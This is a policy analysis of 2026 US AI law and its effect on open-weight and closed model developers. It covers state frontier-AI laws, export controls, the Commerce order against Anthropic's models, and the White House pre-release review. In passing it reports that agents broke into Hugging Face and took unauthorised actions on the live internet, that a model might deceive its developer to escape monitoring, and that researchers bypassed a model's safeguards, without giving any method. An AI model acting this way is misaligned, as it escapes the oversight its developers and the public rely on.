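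Both states' deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what the developer knows. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, and New York allows 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one occurred. Neither law requires a developer to search for incidents involving downloaded copies. When she signed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul said that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amendment does not include that assurance, but an open-weight developer has little need for it because the deadline depends on its own knowledge.

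Some reportable incidents are more likely to involve closed models. One is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers do not monitor models running on other people's computers, so this is less likely to apply to open models. Another is unauthorised modification of weights that leads to death or injury. It is hard to see how a modification could be unauthorised if an open licence allows any change, but removing safeguards might count if the licence forbids it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep. A rule on keeping logs would affect closed developers more, since they have the logs.

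In its risk assessment, a developer can disregard dangerous information that its model provides if people can already get it from a source other than an AI model. That exemption is narrower than many open-weight developers would like. If a downloadable model can already explain how to make a particular toxin, the developer of a new model can't leave the toxin out of its assessment for that reason, although under the marginal-risk standard it could argue that its release adds little. The practical effect is limited, because the law requires the developer to disclose the risk but doesn't forbid the release.

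People who modify or host an open-weight model usually have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model isn't one either, unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. So a company could remove the safeguards from a published model and sell access to the result without filing a report in either state. The original developer isn't responsible for that company's reports either, which leaves a gap in the laws.

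Developers who publish their models' weights have a harder time withdrawing from a state. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A closed developer could block users there, but an open-weight developer can't stop New Yorkers from running copies. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues more generally that open-source developers cannot easily keep their products out of individual states. This disadvantage is small as long as developers' duties consist mostly of publishing documents.

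### The 2026 California amendments

Open-source developers have had more trouble with state laws that were not about frontier models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how they persuaded California legislators to revise the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. The Act requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The Act also seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for compliance.

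The amending bill, AB 1856, limits the rules to complete consumer operating systems and applications. It also excludes anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. CyberInsider reported that both houses passed the bill unanimously in late August 2026 and that it then needed only the governor's signature. The digital rights group EFF thought the change would substantially reduce the threat to open-source developers but was unsure what would happen when a company built an open-source system into a commercial product.

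A dispute about labels on AI-generated content concerned open weights more directly. California's SB 942, passed in 2024, requires providers of popular generative AI systems to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio they generate. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add these markers, and must revoke the licence if it learns that the licensee has removed that ability. GitHub, which hosts software projects, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable. They proposed that developers should only have to tell users about good practice in their documentation.

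The June 2026 version of SB 1000, an amending bill, partly accommodated open-weight developers. It required providers to act only against an "identifiable" licensee and stated that they did not have to monitor or investigate licensees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). An open-weight developer would therefore have no duty to track down thousands of anonymous downloaders. But the same version extended the law to systems with fewer than a million monthly users, which would cover small open-source projects that the original law left out.

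The revocation rule remained controversial. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports open-source projects, circulated a letter disputing the companies' claim that the rule conflicted with open-source licences. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a post on the blog The Build, also found the rule in a later draft less alarming than its critics suggested. It focused more on the risk that websites hosting other people's models could face $5,000 penalties and might respond by blocking users or refusing uploads.

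Slater concludes that open-source developers should not be exempt from regulation, but that their duties should reflect what they know and control. He adds that getting a bill changed takes legal and technical expertise. OpenAI or Microsoft can pay for that, while volunteers may learn of a bill only after it passes. This disadvantage isn't written into any statute, but it probably harms small projects more than the reporting duties in SB 53, which are unlikely ever to apply to them.

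### Liability for other people's misuse

Reporting duties are mild compared with liability for what third parties do with a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published a month before California enacted SB 53, argues that uncertainty about this liability puts open models at a disadvantage and discourages their release, as do export controls and proposals to license developers. Several states, including California and New York, had tried to make frontier developers more liable when others misuse or modify their models. The bills often exempted cheaper models, but the commentary warns of a "regulatory cliff" at the threshold, beyond which developers can't tell what they might owe.

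On this view, the problem is that reasonable care has no settled meaning. Legislators, agencies and courts have interpreted it in very different ways, and the customs they can draw on come mostly from closed developers. An open-weight developer can't tighten its safeguards later, so it must accept all of this uncertainty at release. It may therefore decide not to publish, even if its model would have done more good than harm.

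SB 1047 shows that this worry was reasonable. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of other developers of "comparably powerful models". Most of those models would have been closed, and their developers' plans would have relied on measures that stop working once the weights are public. A court might have taken this difference into account, but a developer of open-weight models could not have counted on it.

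A strong reply is that an open-weight developer lacks control over its model because it chose to give it up, knowing it could not reverse the decision. The commentary concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. If a developer can foresee that people will remove the safeguards and use the model to attack hospitals, it seems odd to excuse the developer because it can no longer stop them. That would reward companies for giving up control. The victims had no say in the decision. Slater's principle doesn't clearly help the developer either, since the developer has complete control before release and may know a good deal about the danger.

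The reply works best for specific dangers that tests reveal before release. It is a weaker case for liability in general, because almost any misuse of a general-purpose technology is foreseeable in some sense. A developer also receives little of the benefit that others get from its published weights, so making it pay for all of the harm would discourage some releases that are good for society. A sensible rule would probably hold developers responsible for serious risks that competent testing would have found, and define competent testing in advance. SB 1047 attempted to hold developers responsible for such risks but left much of the definition of testing to future guidance.

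The laws that California and New York passed adopt neither position. They fine large developers for failing to publish or report required information, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks. Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a violation. A large developer could comply with both laws while publishing the weights of a dangerous model, provided it disclosed the danger honestly and its framework allowed the release. The RAISE Act also states that it gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

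So the commentary's objection has little force against these two laws. The commentary even suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations, shared findings and a documented decision about release, which in some ways goes further than either state did. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing liability law in place, so a victim might still sue a developer for negligence. The uncertainty that the commentary describes would then return, for closed developers as well as open ones. An executive order of December 2025 adds to this uncertainty by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

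No company is documented to have delayed or cancelled a release because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The commentary mentions that Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, but it doesn't attribute either decision to a state law. Both decisions came before California enacted SB 53. An effect could go unnoticed because companies rarely explain why they didn't publish something. The RAISE Act also doesn't take effect until January 2027. Still, a large effect would be surprising because the two laws require so little after release.

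## US export controls on model weights and on access to closed models

The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish information, but federal export law can stop a company from supplying a model at all. The US Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, though it hardly applies to weights that anyone can download.

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad or to share some kinds of technology with a foreigner inside the United States.

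### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations exclude most things that are already public. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified software or technology as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security then can't require a licence for it, whoever downloads it.

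US export law can be stricter about sending model weights to one foreign company than about publishing them for everyone. When OpenAI posted the weights of its gpt-oss models, it needed no export licence for copies that went to China, because of the exclusion for published weights. Sending unpublished weights to a single Chinese company would have been an export and might have required a licence.

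The wording leaves some doubt about models with restrictive licences. A licence that forbids passing on copies restricts "further dissemination", so BIS could argue that the model isn't published. If the licence only forbids certain uses, the model probably still counts as published, since anyone may share the weights.

The exclusion also has two exceptions. The EAR still covers some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights, because anyone can load either kind of file into a machine and use it. BIS could try to add a third exception for the weights of dangerous models.

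That would raise a constitutional problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

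### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on closed models' weights through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York later adopted. Developers needed a licence to send such weights to any country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance.

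BIS reasoned that storing an advanced model abroad, even in an allied country, makes it easier for China or another adversary to steal. But it accepted that American companies might need to keep models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. It therefore let companies headquartered in listed allied countries receive the weights without a licence, provided they stored them securely and outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

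The rule also covered some foreign developers. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights produced abroad came under American law if the data centre that produced them used chips on the US control list. A closed developer in India that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to move the weights to a data centre in Brazil, but not to publish them.

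Open weights were outside the control because of the exclusion for published information. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model, as an article in the National Law Review explains. Companies could train an open-weight model further and keep the result private, up to a limit. The two thresholds were:

- Compute above which a closed model's weights needed a licence: the larger of 10^26 and M
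- Further training a company could add to an open-weight model: the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and M / 4

M is the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that was Llama 3.1 405B, M was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the thresholds stayed at 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^25. If a company then published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the thresholds would rise to 4 × 10^26 and 10^26. Closed competitors with models trained with up to 4 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence, because a foreign government could download something similar.

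This principle was sensible, but compute was a poor measure of capability. DeepSeek-V3 was at least as capable as Llama but took less than a tenth of the compute to train, so publishing it did not raise the threshold. As open-weight developers became more efficient, American companies could have needed licences to export closed models that were weaker than open-weight ones.

The rule would still have placed only a limited burden on closed developers, because it controlled model weights but not hosted access. A customer in Jakarta who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives only the model's output. A company could therefore have served customers worldwide from American servers without applying for an export license.

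### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Some accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, incorrectly say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

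The repeal was slow. BIS sent a regulation to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 19 November, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that BIS also removed the legal definition of "model weights" and the provision on weights trained abroad.

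The rule therefore cost closed developers little beyond whatever they spent preparing for it. It was still formally in force in June 2026, when Commerce wanted to restrict two closed models. Commerce already had a control on the weights of such models but didn't use it. That control would not have helped much, because Anthropic's customers never received any weights.

### The order against Anthropic

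Anthropic released Fable 5, the widely available version of its most capable model, in early June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, which had some of its cybersecurity safeguards removed, only to vetted organisations. The order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Fable 5 launched on 9 June, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users, so it had disabled both models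 for everyone by midnight. The National Security Agency was among the users that lost access to Mythos.

On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that let a group of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* put the group at around 100 organisations. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The reason for the difference was presumably that the government knew who the Mythos users were.

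Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such bypasses are.

### Is a model a controlled item?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. For this letter to bind Anthropic's customers, a model had to be subject to the EAR, using it over the internet had to count as an export,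 and the provisions Commerce cited had to allow a restriction on every foreign person.

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

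Commerce could probably overcome this objection. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights are information and, together with the architecture, they are the working model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could instead be treated as the technology, if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled weapon might qualify. But the letter named the two models and did not mention their answers, and most answers have nothing to do with controlled items.

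### Is hosted access an export?

The government's case is weakest on whether access to a closed model counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". When a customer asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives text. The model stays on Anthropic's servers, and the customer never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

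BIS's statements support Anthropic here. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on its website in June. In 2016 BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

The Commerce Department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories could train their own models on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation, so access to the answers may provide much of what the weights would. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has warned that Chinese developers copy its models this way.

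The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Skilled people can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues that a model's answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could use it for distillation.

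The analogy is imperfect because distilling a model may be cheaper than reverse engineering a program. But the order also covered people who had no prospect of distilling anything, such as an accountant in Toronto who used Fable 5 to write emails. A rule against large-scale extraction would have been much easier to defend on this ground.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weak evidence at most, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. BIS's behaviour in November is perhaps better evidence. When it wanted to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, it required a licence to export or transfer the chips to the data centre, so it didn't have to call the remote use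 an export.

The exclusion for published information further complicates Commerce's position. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could invoke it because the software was widely disseminated. This argument seems weak for the model itself, since nobody outside the company could obtain a copy. But Commerce was treating use of the model as equivalent to receiving it, and anyone could sign up to use Fable 5, so on that view offering it to the public begins to resemble publishing it. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers do with the service. The argument also wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

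If hosted access is not an export, very little of the order applies. It could still have covered foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights.

### Could the order cover every foreign person?

Commerce cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That is a natural basis for keeping Fable 5 from China's military intelligence services, but not from Canadians or a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

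The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This is the better basis for a worldwide restriction because it concerns the technology more than the buyer. But it is still a power over exports, so it can't be used to restrict hosted access if that access isn't an export.

Other laws might not have given Commerce what it wanted. The US Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, and in that respect reach further than export controls. But Congress has barred the use of the sanctions power against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown proposes a more orderly approach within export law, in which BIS would publish a temporary control with technical criteria that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance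 which capabilities concern the government.

### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that the order restricted informational materials.

Commerce lifted the controls a week later. This gave the company most of what it had asked for and may have left the judge with nothing to decide. No ruling appears to have been reported. Commerce's theory that hosted access is an export therefore remains untested in court, and officials could use it again. R Street expects some future administration to use it against whichever company that administration finds inconvenient.

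### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

Commerce gave little public explanation. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific national security rationale. Officials and the company later indicated that the government feared ordinary Fable 5 users could obtain hacking capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but thinks public reports about the models' capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services.

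There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the fear was justified, each day of access could have helped an attacker, whereas the government could restore access to a hosted model later if the fear proved unfounded. But the suspension also did immediate harm by taking the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in the report were minor and common to other models, and that they didn't give the public the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users. R Street reports that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict. It also points out that the order came ten days after an executive order on AI security that ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models.

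Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February after Anthropic refused to relax limits on military uses of its models, and the two were still in court. The suspicion is understandable but hard to confirm, and officials may just have reacted to the one report they received. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, so its concern wasn't confined to Anthropic.

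Critics also argued that the order was futile. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the reversal partly to the fact that comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show similar cyber capabilities. If so, the order mainly inconvenienced law-abiding customers. But Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards, so the reversal doesn't show that officials accepted this argument.

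The order was possible only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on launch day, they would have been outside the EAR by 12 June, and Commerce could not have recalled the copies with a letter.

### Where controls can still reach open-weight models

Khawam argues that even after developers lose control of a model's weights by publishing them, export controls can still reduce the model's risks, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. R Street is more pessimistic about software in general, arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can inspect, and that a cloud service has none.

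The events of June suggest that R Street is wrong about hosted models. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, since both models were off within hours, but they were poorly suited to separating foreigners from Americans. R Street is right that users can disguise their location and that an American could pass a model's answers to anyone.

Published weights have no equivalent, because no single company controls access to the model. Another commentary in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Current law excludes published information from export controls, so BIS would first have to create an exception.

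Under the existing rules, controls might work at three earlier points. One is the period before publication. Until a developer posts its weights, they are unpublished technology and the exclusion doesn't protect them. Commerce could send the developer a letter requiring a licence for exports, much as it did with Anthropic, and the developer would at least have to consider whether uploading the weights counted as an export. This avoids the dispute about hosted access, since anyone who downloads the weights receives the technology. However, the government would be stopping a publication in advance, so Vagle's concern about the First Amendment would fully apply. The government would also have to learn before release how dangerous the model was, but the White House's review exempts open models.

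Export controls could also cover access to closed models that an open-weight developer might distil. Controls on large-scale querying by Chinese laboratories could slow the spread of capabilities into open weights without restricting the weights themselves. They would depend on Commerce's untested theory of hosted access or on a new law. They would also be hard to enforce, because a laboratory can spread its queries over many accounts in several countries.

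Controls on the chips that developers need for training have a firmer legal basis. They are also the only measure here that can affect a Chinese developer that trains its own open-weight models and publishes them from China. American export law can't stop that developer from uploading its weights, but chip controls can make its next model more expensive to train.

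## The White House review of closed models before release

President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily show their most powerful models to the government before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took the stricter step of ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worked out the details of the voluntary arrangement over the summer and applied it only to closed models.

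### From the NTIA report to the June 2026 order

Federal policy had been fairly friendly to open weights under both parties. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led the Commerce Department to study models with downloadable weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) assessed the marginal risk of open weights and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It did not rule out later restrictions, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and act if the risks grew.

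The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models. According to CSET, the plan argued that the United States must lead in "open models founded on American values" and proposed making computing power easier for researchers and companies to obtain. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) adds that the plan treated leading American open models as strategically valuable because other countries might adopt them as standards.

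By the following spring, officials were more worried about what the newest models could do to computer networks. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register. The order required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the government and the developer would choose together. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and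 Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order defines covered models by what they can do and does not distinguish between open and closed models. That distinction first appeared in the framework. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model.

### What companies learned on 4 August

Administration officials presented the framework on 4 August to a small group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret, and it remained so in mid-October. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended the briefings or heard about them afterwards.

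Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the capabilities as cybersecurity and hacking, measured by benchmarks. Ramkumar's sources expected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to cooperate, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not. Many closed developers therefore have no more to do under the framework than open-weight developers.

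Officials from several agencies would run the review, and they encouraged developers to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who used it. The developer's employees would have limited access.

The framework covers only closed models. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". That assurance applies only to released models, so officials could later extend the review to unreleased open models without contradicting it.

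Keeping the exact hacking test secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew it could train a model to do badly on it, and publishing it might help attackers. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that argument but says there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems right, because a company outside the briefing can't tell whether its next model is covered, or what it would have to do if it were. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text.

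### What a review costs a closed developer

The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that the order contains no penalty for opting out and no power to delay a release. Even so, Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if somebody later raised safety concerns about the model. Anthropic's experience in June gave them good reason for this worry.

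The review's main drawback is delay. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the public normally gets it later, so customers can wait longer than a month. How much this matters depends on how quickly competitors catch up. If a closed developer finishes a model four months before any open-weight developer can match it, a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of the time in which the company could sell the model without competition from a free, downloadable equivalent.

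That calculation assumes the open-weight developers are working independently. If they rely on distilling the new model, they can't start until they have access to it, so the review delays them too. The closed developer then loses a month of revenue but keeps most of its lead. The review doesn't slow an open-weight developer that is already ahead of schedule, since that developer can publish as soon as it is ready.

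The request for nearly finished models makes the delay harder to avoid. If companies could submit early versions, the government could test them while training continued. With a finished model, only the company's own final testing and launch preparations can happen during the review. If those would have taken three weeks, a full 30-day review adds about nine days, but if the model was ready to ship, it adds all 30.

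The limits on employees' use of unreleased models may also hurt AI companies. Companies use these models for programming, research and other internal work, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the reported terms seem to restrict this. One argument for such a limit is safety. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were using an unreleased model, which a review aimed only at public release could easily have missed. But going 30 days without its best model would hurt a company that relies on it to build the next one, and it is unclear from the accounts how strict the limit is.

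Delays from the review also harm customers. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a company waiting for a new model that fixes a security flaw in the old one. The company may have to keep using the flawed model for another month, even though the developer has already fixed the problem.

There are few delays to measure. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI held back its latest models while the administration completed the framework, but no public record shows how long any review under the finished framework has taken.

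### What a review may bring

The review may benefit closed developers because the trusted partners are potential early customers. The order aims to protect critical infrastructure, so the partners will probably include banks, hospitals and utilities with money to spend on security. Some developers gave selected customers early access before the order, so the partner phase may add little delay of its own. However, the government now helps choose the partners, and Hayes and colleagues report concern among policy analysts that an administration could use this role against companies that fall out of favour.

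The review may also make customers trust a model more. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers feared that buyers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exemption could therefore hurt open developers as well as help them. Companies that work with open weights told her they didn't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) suggests that the difference between reviewed and exempt models had begun to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing between suppliers.

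So far this is mostly a prediction. The reporting names no bank or retailer that rejected an open model because the government hadn't tested it, and open models' advantages in price and privacy may well matter more. The effect would be much larger if federal agencies began to require reviewed models in their contracts. An open-weight developer that was exempt from review and had no way to get one would then lose those contracts. Hayes and colleagues warn that voluntary standards often end up in procurement rules.

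A review also gives a closed developer no legal protection. The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could cooperate for the full 30 days, release its model and still receive a letter from the Commerce Department a week later. In practice, officials might hesitate to restrict a model they had just examined. For a company about to launch an expensive product, that hesitation may be worth more than the partners.

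### Why the White House left out open models

The White House did not publicly explain the exclusion, according to Tech Brew, which suggested two likely reasons. One was to encourage American companies to build open models that could compete with cheap Chinese ones. This fits what the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference on the day of the briefing. He said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", Nextgov reported, and called it vital for start-ups that might otherwise lack access to advanced systems. A 30-day review would probably be harder on such companies than on OpenAI.

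Cairncross also argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That may be a reason to prefer a voluntary framework, but it applies equally to closed models, so it doesn't help explain the exclusion of open-weight models.

The review in the June order is about how well a model can hack, and removing a model's safeguards doesn't make that result less accurate. Tech Brew also suggested that testing open models is fairly pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards after downloading them, which would be a good objection to a review that tested safeguards. If anything, a test without safeguards describes an open model more accurately than a closed one, because users of the open model will soon have a version without them.

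The framework could never have covered the most capable open models, which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. A Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Including only American open models would have delayed them while their Chinese competitors released freely. This is probably the best argument for excluding open models, although it concerns competition and not whether the American models are safe.

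The main argument against the exclusion is that nobody can recall an open model, so officials can act on a danger only before release. A review is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. Early access for trusted partners before release is also more useful for an open model. A closed developer can give hospitals and banks a head start at any time by restricting who else may use the service, but an open-weight developer can do so only before it publishes, since after that attackers and defenders have the same model.

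Whether this outweighs the competitive argument depends on how capable American open models are. The models that had alarmed officials in August were closed. Britain's AI Security Institute had just disclosed that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If the best American open model was well below that level, exempting it added little risk but was also largely unnecessary, because a threshold based on capability would have left it out anyway. An explicit exclusion matters only once an American open model reaches the frontier, which is when the case for a review is strongest.

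### Whether the exclusion still stands

Officials seem to have recognised this problem from the start. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the 4 August briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later WIRED reported that the change was almost certain. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, which summarised the WIRED article, a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within a few months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried about a "double standard" in which companies avoided open models because those models lacked official approval. They also admitted privately that a 30-day test could hold the technology back.

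No later report appears to confirm that the White House made the change. Because the text is still secret, officials could have amended it without outsiders noticing, and an amendment that covers only models matching Mythos might not have affected any model yet. The safest assumption is that open models remain exempt, but that a developer planning to publish a frontier model can't count on the exemption lasting.

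The administration's next step was a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. These promises concern how a company is run, so they apply to Nvidia, which publishes weights, as much as to Anthropic. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law.

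### The Senate draft and state laws

Congress was already discussing stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

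Much was still undecided, including how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that one option was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

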